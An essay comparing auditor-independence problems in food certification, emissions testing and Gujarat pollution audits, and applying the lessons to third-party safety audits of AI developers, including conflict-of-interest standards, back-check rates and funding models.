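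Bar and Zheng estimated a certifier's leniency from the share of high grades it had given in the months before each audit, since leniency can't be observed directly. A plant manager could have made a similar estimate, because BRC publishes most grades in its directory. Manufacturers were more likely to choose certifiers with a higher share of high grades. They also tended to choose the certifier they had used the year before, and to prefer one with an office nearby. Distance matters because the plant pays for the auditor's travel, and the average site was about 600 miles from the certifier it chose.

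A plant graded B or C still gets its certificate once it corrects the problems the auditor found. But a lower grade usually means more to correct and pay for, and it looks worse to buyers.

An early conference draft, which the two economists marked as preliminary, gives a sense of how strong these preferences might be. Bar and Zheng (2015), in *Strategic Selection of Certifiers*, modelled the choices of 1,648 American sites among 17 certifiers. Each certifier gets a weight for each site, which in the simplest version of the model is:

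weight = exp(3.95 × share of A grades − 0.075 × distance in hundreds of miles + 0.16 if BRC rates the certifier "excellent")

The chance that a site chooses a certifier is that certifier's weight divided by the sum of all 17 certifiers' weights. Raising a certifier's share of As by ten percentage points multiplies its weight by about 1.5, while moving its office 100 miles further away cuts the weight by about 7%. So ten more points of As make up for roughly 530 miles of extra distance, or about 340 or 450 miles in the versions with more control variables.

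*Leniency and Loyalty in the Choice of Certifiers* (Bar and Zheng, 2016) describes a strong tendency for plants to return to the same certifier. A plant that returns every year is not shopping around, but its loyalty also means the certifier has more to lose by giving it a harsh grade. One certifier told the economists that it advised new customers to budget $5,000 plus expenses. At that price, a client who would have stayed for five years is worth about $25,000, all of which the certifier loses if a B drives the client away.

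The scheme owner's supervision did not obviously help plants or buyers find strict certifiers. BRC reviews each certifier every six months and awards it up to five stars for things such as following audit procedures, writing good reports and uploading data promptly. In the 2015 data, four-star certifiers gave As to 87.8% of their sites and five-star certifiers to 88.6%, so a buyer who insisted on five stars would have got better paperwork but probably not a stricter audit.

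### Lenient auditors or better clients

A certifier can give many As because it is lenient or because it has good clients, and Bar and Zheng acknowledge that their data can't separate the two. In their draft, sites belonging to companies with several plants got As 93% of the time, compared with 81% for single-site companies. A certifier that audited only multi-site companies could therefore have a share of As 12 points higher than one that audited only single-site companies, even if both graded identically.

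The draft's evidence is also weaker than its sample of 1,648 sites suggests. It gives each certifier a single leniency score, so it effectively compares only 17 companies, and one of the lowest scores, 58%, belongs to a certifier with only 12 sites. It also calculates the scores from the same sites whose choices it tries to explain. The published article improves on this by using only earlier grades, but those could also be high because a certifier had good clients, not because it was lenient. Researchers could settle this by assigning certifiers to plants at random, as an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, did.

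The records do support the conclusion that plants prefer certifiers with a reputation for high grades. That preference is enough to tempt certifiers to grade generously, however they first earned the reputation. In *Certifier competition and audit grades*, Zheng and Bar (2023) followed BRC-certified sites over time and found higher grades where certification bodies faced more competition. They regard this as a warning about conflicts of interest.

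They also found that plants got lower grades the first time they sought certification than they did later. This could be because certification makes plants safer, because plants learn what auditors look for, or because they switch from a strict auditor to a more lenient one. None of these studies compares grades with contamination or illness, so we can't tell from them how many of the As were wrong.

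### What happened when garages competed to test cars

Vehicle emissions tests show the same problem more clearly. New York State licenses private garages to test whether cars pollute too much, and drivers choose the garage. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28,001,355 tests at 11,423 of these garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed a larger share of cars and were more likely to lose the customers they failed.

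Better clients are a much less likely explanation here than in food. The researchers compared cars tested in two ways. Cars built before 1996 went through a tailpipe test, which a mechanic can rig by making temporary adjustments or even by testing a different car. From 2004, newer cars had a computerised check that is harder to fake. Competition raised leniency more for the cars whose results were easier to manipulate. If garages with more competitors nearby just had cleaner cars to test, it's hard to see why the effect would be larger where cheating was easier.

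Garages were lenient mostly to win future business. The fee for a test is small and restricted by the state, but a satisfied driver may bring a garage thousands of dollars a year in servicing and repairs. *The Role of Organizational Scope and Governance in Strengthening Private Monitoring* (Pierce and Toffel, 2013) found that a garage's strictness in the same industry depended on what else it sold and how its owners supervised it. Bennett and colleagues found that garages whose customers were unlikely to leave responded less to competition. Newly opened garages were the most lenient.

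The comparison with food has limits. Passing a dirty car is illegal, whereas giving an A to a plant that deserved a B may be an honest difference of opinion. Food certifiers can also compete on price, which New York's garages mostly could not, so they can win clients without being lenient. But garage inspectors have a machine to tell them whether a car passes, while a food auditor has to judge whether a floor is "easy to clean", which leaves more room for leniency that nobody can prove.

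Each additional rival, up to about the sixth, made garages more lenient. If AI developers choose their own auditors, the rapid growth in audit providers that Brundage and colleagues call for could likewise make lenient auditors easier to find. A new assurance firm with no clients and an uncertain future is in much the same position as a newly opened garage. Keeping the field small also carries a risk, because a developer can put pressure on a sole auditor. But more auditors will lead to stricter audits only if someone other than the audited company rewards strictness.

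### Differences between individual auditors

The choice of individual auditors matters as well as the choice of audit company. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at factories that supply international companies. Audit teams reported fewer violations when one of their members had audited the factory before. Less experienced teams, less trained teams and all-male teams also reported fewer.

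*Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) compared the results of FDA inspections of medical device plants with the recalls that followed. Inspections predicted later recalls better when the investigator was new to the plant than when the same person kept coming back. This is a reason to doubt that, when a returning auditor finds less, it is only because the factory has fixed the problems from last time. If the plants had simply improved, a good result from a familiar investigator should have predicted few recalls at least as well as one from a new investigator.

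Plants don't pay FDA investigators, so money does not explain why these inspections became less informative. More likely, the investigators stopped checking things they had found in order before, or came to trust people they knew. An auditor can therefore become less useful at a site even without a conflict of interest.

The two studies suggest that auditors do better work with experience but worse work once they are familiar with a site. Whoever commissions an audit should therefore look for an experienced auditor who has never visited the site. They should ask for the team members' names, training and past visits, since a certifier with an excellent reputation can still send someone who has only just finished a short course. An AI developer could likewise satisfy the accord by hiring a famous firm that assigns a weak team.

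### Why an unpaid evaluator can still be dependent

AI evaluators often take no money from the developers they examine. In the autumn of 2026, METR, a non-profit evaluator, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, the units by which developers meter model use. Taking no payment removes the simplest reason for leniency, but an evaluator can depend on a developer in other ways.

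Access is the most important of them. Only the developer can give an evaluator access to its unreleased models, internal data and staff. The evaluator's next study, its reputation and often its next grant depend on getting that access again. A developer that disliked the last report can refuse without openly punishing the evaluator, by saying it is too busy.

Offending a client is riskier for an AI evaluator than for a food auditor because there are so few developers. The largest certifier in the 2015 BRC data had 387 American sites, so losing one would have reduced that business by about 0.3%. METR lists five companies with which it has piloted risk assessments: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. If it lost one, it would lose a fifth of them and probably a whole line of research.

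The prospect of a job is a second tie between evaluators and developers. Developers recruit from the small group of people who know how to test their models, and they can offer salaries and shares that a non-profit can't match. Even without an offer, an evaluator may wonder how a harsh report would look to a future employer.

The third tie is through donors. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move among all three. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if investors in oil companies funded the groups that judged those companies.

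The comparison is fair as a test of appearances, but it assumes that the donors want favourable results. Many of the charities he describes fund this work because they fear AI could be catastrophic, and an evaluator who depends on their money could just as easily lean towards finding danger. A donor with shares in one developer might welcome a harsh report on a competing developer. Readers need to know what donors stand to gain or fear because the direction of the bias is hard to guess.

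There is some evidence that dependence on access does not silence evaluators. Alongside its study of Anthropic, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. That was an awkward conclusion to publish about a company that had given it access. Developers also have a reason not to shut out a well-known evaluator after a critical report, since doing so would attract attention.

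We can't infer from one public disagreement how often evaluators soften a sentence or leave a question unasked, because nobody outside sees those decisions. The terms of access also seem to be improving. METR thanked four developers in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) for more editorial independence than earlier outside evaluations had allowed. The thanks were no doubt deserved, but they suggest that auditors do not yet have independence by right and still rely on developers to grant it.

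A legal right of access would make evaluators less dependent on the developer. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of AI, analyses draft rules on how the European Commission may examine general-purpose models. The draft covers access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), the infrastructure that hosts it, and everything the developer's own employees can reach. Under such a rule, an evaluator working for the Commission could get access even if the developer disliked its last report. It would still have to worry about pleasing the Commission, but the Commission doesn't sell AI models.

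### The evaluators' own independence standard

AI evaluators have written rules for themselves. AEF-1, a standard with a checklist for outside AI evaluations, dates from December 2025 and comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations. The non-profit evaluator Transluce founded and chairs the forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) records that METR's staff contributed to the standard.

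AEF-1 requires that the developer have no "organizational or financial control" over the evaluator, and that the evaluator clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest. One item on the checklist is whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor. Evaluators must also disclose certain shareholdings, including a competitor's stake in the evaluator.

The AI Evaluator Forum asked for more in September 2026 in *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter about evaluators who work inside a developer for an extended period. It says developers should not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant commercial business with it, and the evaluator should accept no reward that depends on its findings. The letter also calls for protection against retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that would continue after an unflattering report.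 More than a hundred people signed it, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. It covers money and lawsuits in more detail than the possibility that a developer could punish an evaluator by not inviting it back.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) attacked AEF-1 in early December. Its best objection is that the employment question covers only people who work for both sides "simultaneously", so someone who left the developer last month, or hopes to join it next month, can truthfully answer no. Scientific journals usually ask about recent ties as well, and PNAS asks about the previous 48 months.

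He gives two examples from real evaluations. During METR's study of Anthropic, one evaluator was in talks with the company about a job, but the answer to the question about simultaneous employment was still no. In the other case, a researcher left OpenAI, joined METR and was credited in a report evaluating OpenAI, but the report's AEF-1 checklist did not show the researcher's recent job at OpenAI.

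Another objection is that AEF-1 forbids control of the auditor by the developer under evaluation but does not expressly forbid control by that developer's competitors. Bak-Coleman points to Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, which became an outside assessor for OpenAI in November 2026. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, had invested in Goodfire the year before. He adds that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and that AEF-1 would require disclosure of the stake if Anthropic still holds it.

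He also says the standard is too lenient about ties to family, friends and colleagues, has no remedy for the hope of future access, and lets donors keep undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The only response he mentions came before the second post, when people involved in the Forum's work pointed him to AEF-1.

A defender of the standard could fairly answer that its general duty to disclose potential conflicts is broader than its checklist. We know about the job talks because METR disclosed them, and Bak-Coleman links to that disclosure. He also quotes METR's own policy, under which the test is whether a reasonable outsider would trust the assessment materially less after reading the full details of a conflict. That is a better test than asking about simultaneous employment.

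But a checklist is for evaluators who would rather not think about the general duty, and this one would miss the most obvious conflicts. That repeats the problem of checkbox compliance in a document meant to keep auditors honest. An easy fix would be for the question to cover the past four years and any job talks during the evaluation.

Enforcing the standard is harder than wording it. Evaluators fill in their own AEF-1 checklists, and the Forum's members helped write the standard that applies to them. Food certifiers at least cannot accredit themselves.

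### Independence and scarce expertise

Strict rules on independence would leave few qualified auditors, because the people who best understand how a leading developer trains, tests and protects its models have mostly worked for one. Frontier Model Forum (2025), the leading developers' own association, lists both independence and added expertise among the reasons to use outside assessors. An auditor with no conflicts of interest but no expertise would serve neither purpose.

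METR's study of Anthropic shows how few auditors are available. According to Bot Mutiny, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people at the company for over eleven weeks. Disqualifying one full-time person from a team that size would remove 40% of its labor. Six such studies at once, one for each company that has promised to hire an auditor by the end of December, would need about fifteen people, even if each examined only one question, as METR's did.

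The trade-off between independence and expertise is much easier in food than in AI. Thousands of people have run food plants, and an auditor can learn to inspect a packing shed without having worked for the grower. A food buyer can therefore insist on independence and lose little expertise. In AI, the same rule could leave the audit to people who need the developer to explain what they are looking at, which would be a worse form of dependence.

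Limiting what people with ties to the developer may do is more sensible than excluding them. Bak-Coleman cites the panels of American heart specialists that write treatment guidelines. A panel member with a relevant tie to a company may join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations that tie affects. An AI audit team could likewise let a former employee explain how the developer's systems work and suggest where to look, while someone without ties interprets the evidence and writes the findings. The joint teams that Brundage and colleagues recommend would make this division easier.

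The division will not remove all influence, since the person who explains the system shapes what everyone else sees, but a conflicted expert will have to persuade a colleague who can disagree. Future ties probably matter most, because a future salary, unlike a past one, may depend on what the report concludes.

### Selection rules and their costs

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) criticizes outside assessments of AI for still relying on vendors the companies select. As long as that continues, the board committee that receives the audit should choose the auditor, and the product team whose model is being audited should have no say. The committee should also record every evaluator it approached and why any were not hired, so that it is documented if a developer rejects four candidates before finding an agreeable fifth.

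Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and would standardise the terms of engagement so that companies can't shop for favourable ones. Full disclosure should also cover work for the developer or its competitors in the past four years, current talks about a job, close relatives' interests, donors' stakes and free resources such as tokens. Disclosing all this takes a few days of paperwork and means giving up some privacy, which might put off a few good people. A bigger weakness is that disclosure doesn't remove the conflict. The field is so small that nearly every evaluator will have something to disclose, and readers may stop paying attention.

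Cooling-off periods go further by barring people from auditing a company they recently left, or from joining one they recently audited. Brundage and colleagues want both. A two-year bar on auditing a former employer would immediately exclude some of the best-informed people, and much of what they knew would be out of date by the time it ended. A one-year bar on joining the audited company removes nobody from today's teams and directly addresses the conflict of interest that arises when auditors hope to work there. It also makes evaluation a less attractive career, so evaluation organisations would have to pay more or accept that some talented people will go straight to a developer. If a commissioner can adopt only one bar, it should be the one on joining the audited company.

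The studies of returning auditors are a reason to rotate auditors. The SQF food scheme already limits an auditor to three certification cycles in a row at the same site. For AI, the rule should apply to individuals more than to organisations, because there are too few capable organisations to take turns. New people need time to learn a developer's systems, perhaps weeks of an eleven-week visit. Replacing half the team each time would keep some of that knowledge and still bring in people who haven't got used to overlooking certain problems. Rotating individuals won't make an evaluation organisation less dependent on the developer for access, though, because the organisation will still want to return.

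Banning auditors from advising the firms they audit removes the motive the garage had, which was the hope of selling repairs. It also stops auditors from judging their own advice. Accreditation rules already forbid food certifiers from consulting for the clients they certify, but the Jensen Farms audits fell outside that system, and one of the auditors may also have advised the growers on their equipment.

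AI evaluators have not separated the roles of adviser and auditor. METR's progress report describes how it has helped AI companies develop their frontier safety policies, and an auditor would measure the companies partly against those policies. The advice has probably improved the policies. If METR gave it free, the Forum's condition about other commercial business would not cover it, so a ban has to include unpaid advice.

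This rule may have the most serious drawbacks. Developers would lose guidance from some of the few people able to give it, and evaluators would lose a way of making models safer that may do more good than an audit. But the ban can be narrow. An auditor should be free to explain exactly how a safeguard failed and what a working one would have to achieve, but should leave the design to someone else. An organisation that wants to do both kinds of work could advise one developer and audit another, and wait a few years before swapping the two roles. Even that would be awkward with only half a dozen leading developers, because an organisation that advised three could audit only the other three.

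## Paying auditors and checking their work

When a company pays for its own audit, the auditor has a reason to please it, even if they have no other ties. The company also has little reason to pay for a thorough audit. Mark Jarvis, the head of the audit firm Steritech, told Food Safety News that manufacturers "will choose cheap and easy over expensive and rigorous" if they can. In 2009 a private food audit could cost as little as $1,000, while the FDA spent about $8,000 to inspect a plant, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists (2009).

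Lytton and McAllister (2014), in *Oversight in Private Food Safety Auditing*, argue that this conflict of interest is built into any system in which the audited party pays the auditor. If they are right, rules about who may audit will achieve less than changing how auditors are paid. Four economists tested such a change with auditors who measured factory pollution in India.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

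In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, India, ordered plants with a high potential to pollute to have yearly environmental audits, because government inspections seemed unable to enforce the pollution limits. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the state's pollution regulator.

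*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes audit rules in Gujarat that looked strict. Audit teams needed four members with relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. An audit firm could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and one that filed false reports could lose its right to audit. Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants agreed that the reports were unreliable.

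The low price of audits suggested why. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average (roughly $480 at the time), but taking and analysing all the required samples cost about 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study. Many auditors therefore can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

The economists sent independent engineers to repeat the measurements at a sample of plants. For the soot and dust in boiler smoke, auditors had reported 7% of plants above the legal limit, but the engineers found 59% above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with only 19% of the engineers' readings. If plants had cleaned their smoke just enough to comply, the engineers' readings should have clustered in that range too. Across all pollutants, the engineers found 56% of readings within the limit, while the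 auditors reported roughly 85%. The study uses that gap of 29 percentage points to estimate how often auditors gave a false pass.

### What happened when plants lost control of the fee

The experiment covered 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities. The economists randomly assigned 233 to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

Under the new system, a plant had to accept an auditor the researchers had chosen at random. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit. Engineers from independent colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew this percentage but not which visits the engineers would repeat. In the second year, the researchers tied pay to accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' earned 52,500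 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

False passes fell by about 80%, from 29 percentage points to roughly five. Some firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 in the second year. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant assigned to it than at a plant that had hired it, so the drop did not happen simply because the new system attracted more honest firms.

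Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. (A standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary.) Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution. The 0.21 estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and it falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the economists cap the highest readings.

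The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, and many were still over the limit afterwards. This fits the way the regulator punished offenders, which gave the dirtiest plants the most to fear from an honest audit. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its power in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% where it was over ten times the limit.

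The economists tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and that the cleaner air and water were worth $7,300, but they warn that both estimates depend on strong assumptions.

### Four changes tested as one

The experiment can't show which change made auditors more honest, because every plant in the new system got all the changes together. This matters for AI because a developer might adopt only the cheapest part and cite Gujarat as evidence that it works.

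Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. An auditor who gets a higher fee but no supervision can pocket the extra money or pass some of it back to the client. Back-checks help less if plants still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency still wins business. Random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of taking samples. These arguments are convincing, but the experiment did not test them.

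The evidence on two of the parts, accuracy pay and back-checks, is weaker. When accuracy pay began, the pollution that auditors reported at plants in the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the comparison group. The pay may have caused this, but the researchers had also just shown auditors their first-year scores and drawn a new set of auditors for the second year, so the rise could have other causes. The evidence on back-checks comes from the end of the experiment, when engineers began repeating measurements at the comparison plants as well. Audit firms that had recently had a reading checked at a comparison plant then reported more accurately at other comparison plants, though the economists call this result tentative.

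Persuaded by the results, Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment and accuracy checks for its environmental auditors on 23 January 2015, according to 3ie, a non-profit that funds evaluations of public policy and supported the study. The decision shows that the regulator thought the design was practical, but not that auditors stayed honest after the researchers left. Duflo and colleagues worried that, over a longer period, the people doing the back-checks might begin to collude with the auditors.

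Differences between AI audits and pollution audits also make the reform harder to copy. Gujarat's auditors measured chemicals with standard equipment, whereas an AI auditor often has to judge whether a safeguard is good enough. Gujarat's regulator could make a plant accept an auditor it had not chosen, but under the White House accord nobody can make an AI developer do so. Learning a developer's systems also takes far longer than learning the layout of a factory's drains. Where auditors need more time to learn what they are auditing, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning them for more than one year.

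### How many audits to back-check

A back-check rate of 20% deters cheating only if auditors make enough visits for the risk to add up. If an auditor falsifies *n* separate visits and a checker repeats each visit with probability *r*, the chance that the checker repeats at least one of them is

1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*

If each falsified visit has a 20% chance of being caught, the chance of catching an auditor who falsifies ten visits is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. With three visits it is only 49%. The visits have to be separate because engineers who return to a plant can repeat several readings at once, so ten false readings from one day at one plant give the checker only one chance to catch the auditor.

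| Falsified visits | Chance of at least one back-check at a 20% rate | Rate needed for an 89% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89% | 20% |
| 6 | 74% | 31% |
| 3 | 49% | 52% |
| 1 | 20% | 89% |

In Gujarat, an audit team could visit 15 plants three times each in a year. An AI evaluator may audit only one or two developers, so it has fewer audits that could be back-checked. A commissioner would have to back-check at least half of all AI audits to deter a dishonest auditor as much as a 20% rate deters a busy pollution auditor.

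These figures assume that a back-check always exposes a false result. If it does so only half the time, the chance of catching the auditor who falsifies ten visits falls from 89% to 65%, and the chance for three visits falls from 49% to 27%. AI evaluators should expect the lower figures at first, because two competent teams can honestly reach different results.

Fixing the number of back-checks is also better than leaving it to chance. If six companies each have one audit next year and each audit has a 20% chance of a back-check, there is a 26% chance that none of them is checked. Drawing three of the six by lot guarantees three checks and gives each audit a 50% chance of being checked.

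### What a back-check of an AI audit would involve

In one respect, AI audits are easier to back-check than pollution audits. A factory's emissions change from day to day, so an auditor and the engineer who rechecks the factory will get different readings even if both are honest. An AI developer can keep an exact copy of the model the auditor tested, and a second team can run the same tests on it. A model can answer the same question differently each time, so the results won't match perfectly, but the checkers can calculate how much variation to expect. If a model refuses 96% of harmful requests, chance alone would often move that figure by about two percentage points in a repeat with 100 requests, whereas a drop to 80% would need another explanation.

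Repeating the auditor's tests shows whether the auditor reported them truthfully, but an auditor can truthfully report tests that were too easy. The second team should therefore spend part of its time running its own tests and checking a sample of the records and interviews behind the auditor's conclusions. If it takes two days to break a safeguard that the auditor described as strong after two months, the auditor may have been lenient or just less skilled. A buyer needs to know about the missed weakness in either case, but the auditor should be punished only for leniency.

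Paying for accuracy is riskier in AI for the same reason. In Gujarat an auditor could earn the bonus only by matching a physical measurement. An AI auditor who earns more for agreeing with the second team has an incentive to guess what that team will say, and perhaps to leave out an unusual finding that the team might miss. A bonus for each problem found would be worse, since it would reward exaggeration. It seems safer to pay AI auditors a flat fee and publish any serious disagreement.

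The second team should not compete with the first or depend on it for favours. Gujarat's engineers came from colleges that audited a different class of plant, so they never competed for clients with the auditors they checked. AI evaluators all work for the same few developers, and two that regularly check each other may start to go easy on each other. The government institutes in Britain and America are better placed to do back-checks because they have the skills and do not sell audits. But the developer would have to promise access before the random selection, or it could refuse the second team.

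### Who checks food auditors

Food certification bodies have more supervisors than Gujarat's auditors had, but the supervisors seldom repeat an auditor's work without warning. Some scheme owners re-audit a small sample of certified sites, which comes close to a back-check. More often, an assessor goes along and watches the auditor work, which is called a witnessed audit. Food Manufacture's *Former FSA deputy director of regulatory compliance* (2025) lists witnessed audits, training and examinations among the ways strong schemes test competence. A witnessed audit can show whether an auditor knows how to inspect a drain, but it is much less likely to show whether they bother to do it when alone.

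The same article describes a more promising check, in which certification bodies send data on their audit outcomes, the faults they found and consumer feedback to a scheme for independent review. A scheme owner can use such data to decide where to send a second auditor, though they can't prove leniency, because some certifiers have better clients. If one certifier gives top grades to 95% of its plants and another gives them to 70% of similar plants, the first certifier's plants are the obvious place to start.

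Competition can weaken this supervision too. A scheme owner that expels a lenient certifier may lose the certifier's clients to a rival scheme. The owner therefore has a reason to tolerate leniency, which is a conflict of interest similar to the auditor's.

The extra layers can still help. In *The Taming of the Stew*, Lytton (2017) argues from a study of food safety that adding overseers can reduce the conflict between rule-makers and auditors without reproducing it at the next level. One reason to believe him is that an overseer that depends on certifiers for its income can still be strict if they can't switch to another overseer. A British certification body can't easily escape a strict assessment by UKAS, the country's only national accreditation body. In the United States, several accreditation bodies compete, so a certifier that dislikes one can approach another.

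Lytton and McAllister reviewed the existing checks in 2014 and found them insufficient. In the Canadian lawyer Ronald Doering's summary, they concluded that rigorous auditing lacks financial incentives. The checks can punish auditors for breaking procedure but seldom reward them for spending an extra day in the plant and finding a problem.

Nobody is responsible for combining the results of different audits, either. Footprint's *Who's policing the food police?* describes a British poultry plant in West Bromwich, owned by 2 Sisters, that held approval from both BRC and Red Tractor, another British food assurance scheme. BRC's chief executive, Mark Proctor, admitted to a parliamentary committee that there was no systematic process for combining different bodies' audits, and so "no single overarching view" of standards in a plant. Two auditors could each see half of a serious problem without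 knowing about the other half.

The American government supervises only a small part of food auditing. A 2011 law required the FDA to set up a voluntary programme in which it recognises accreditation bodies, which then accredit certification bodies. According to FDA guidance, the programme covers audits of foreign food firms, so audits of American plants for American buyers, like those at Jensen Farms, fall outside it. *The Battle between Public and Private Food Safety Standards*, in the Yale Journal on Regulation, calls the programme's reach relatively limited because importers can use the certificates mainly to get faster entry for their goods or to satisfy the FDA about food it considers risky.

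### The allegations against Delve

A dispute over security certificates shows how hard it is for a customer to judge an auditor from the paperwork. Delve is an American start-up whose AI software helps companies prepare for security and privacy audits. In spring 2026, a pseudonymous writer who claimed to be a former client accused it of fraud. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reports the allegations that Delve generated fake compliance reports and that its "US-based auditors" were shells for certification mills abroad. According to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the writer also alleged that Delve sent customers to audit firms that rubber-stamped the reports.

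Delve's founders deny all this. They called the posts a "coordinated smear campaign" that relied on fabricated claims, selected screenshots and data taken out of context. According to TechInformed, the company says that it does not fake evidence and that independent auditors, not Delve, issue the final reports.

An anonymous accusation proves nothing about Delve, but the company's defence depends on the auditors having done their own work, which a customer holding a certificate cannot confirm. A back-check could settle the question. An outsider would test the security controls of 20 randomly chosen clients and compare the results with their audit reports, which would give both the accuser and the company better evidence than screenshots. Developers who buy certificates for their AI systems should ask whether anyone has ever back-checked the auditor they are about to hire.

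### Who could pay for AI audits

The pool in the Gujarat experiment held money raised for the study, so plants in the new system did not pay for their audits. The experiment tested what happens when plants no longer control the fee, but not whether companies would accept paying into a pool they don't control, as most versions of the reform would require AI developers to do.

**Developer fees** are the default, and they are fair in that the company creating the risk pays to have it examined. But they mainly serve the developer's interest in a quick and favourable result. The evidence against them includes Gujarat's old system, the studies of lenient certifiers, and research on credit ratings cited by Duflo and colleagues. Strobl and Xia compared a rating agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more where the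 company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Paying in advance would help a little. In 2008 New York's attorney general got the rating agencies to agree to charge up front, so that an issuer could not withhold the fee after a bad result, though it could still take its next bond to another agency.

**Philanthropy** pays for much of today's independent evaluation and lets evaluators work without the developer's money. But it serves the donors' beliefs or financial interests. METR's public disagreement with Anthropic is encouraging, but it is only one case. Donors can also change their minds, which makes grants a poor basis for an audit that has to happen every year. And a charity that pays for a rich company's audit is paying for something the company could easily afford.

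**An industry levy** comes closest to the Gujarat design. Each developer would pay into a pool, perhaps in proportion to its spending on computing power, and someone else would assign and pay the auditors. The levy would serve the developers' shared interest in avoiding a disaster that would discredit them all. But they also share an interest in easy audits, so they should not run the pool.

The cost would be small. METR's study of Anthropic took about 27.5 person-weeks. At an invented price of $10,000 per person-week, such a study costs $275,000. Four a year at each of six companies would cost $6.6 million. Back-checking half of them, at half the original effort, would add $1.65 million. The total is less than $1.4 million per company. But the work would need about 18 full-time experts, who are much harder to find than the money. A voluntary levy would also let the company with the most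 to hide decline to pay.

**Insurers** have a direct financial reason to want accurate audits, since they pay when an audited company causes harm. But their losses are capped at the policy limit. If a policy covers $500 million and an accident causes $50 billion of damage, the insurer bears 1% of the loss. Insurers will therefore care much more about frequent, moderate losses such as data leaks than about the rare catastrophes that AI safety audits exist to prevent. They also set prices from past claims, and there are hardly any for the worst AI risks. This option has the least evidence behind it.

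**Governments** can pay auditors from taxes and give them a legal right of access. In principle, governments serve the public, who would suffer from a false pass, but they also want their own country's AI companies to succeed. A new administration can also cut an institute's budget or change its priorities. Government inspections can fail too, as they did in Gujarat before the court turned to private auditors. The FDA's shortfall in foreign inspections shows that there can be too few public inspectors even when they are independent.

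On this evidence, the most promising arrangement is a levy that developers pay but don't control, with government institutes doing the back-checks. The institutes could then concentrate on repeating a few tests instead of auditing everyone. Until a law requires such a levy, a developer's board committee could copy parts of it. The committee could fix the fee before work starts, pay it in advance, appoint the auditor for several years so that one harsh report doesn't end the contract, and set aside part of the budget for a back-check by an organisation it did not pick. These steps would be weaker than the Gujarat reform, because the company could still choose another auditor when the contract ran out.

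### Who would audit the AI auditors

Several proposals made in 2026 would create a central body for AI auditing. In July, Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. By September, leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before release, according to CNN reporting cited in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026).

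Developers know the most about their own systems and could set up an industry body without waiting for Congress. It could also end auditor shopping if every developer had to use it. But a body that tests models is itself an auditor, and if the developers it audits also fund and govern it, somebody else would still have to check its work.

The comparison with FINRA is useful mainly because of FINRA's legal backing. Stockbrokers pay for it, but the federal Securities and Exchange Commission approves its rules and can overturn its decisions. Brokers must also join to do business with the public. An AI body with the same funding but no public supervisor or compulsory membership would resemble GFSI more than FINRA, and its members would be the suppliers instead of the shops.

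Elon Musk proposed instead that AI companies test one another's models before release. This would reverse the usual conflict of interest, since a competitor gains from finding a fault, and it might produce the strictest tests, at least at first. But because each company would also be tested by the others, they could reach an unspoken agreement to go easy on one another. Few would let a competitor see the internal records needed for an audit, either.

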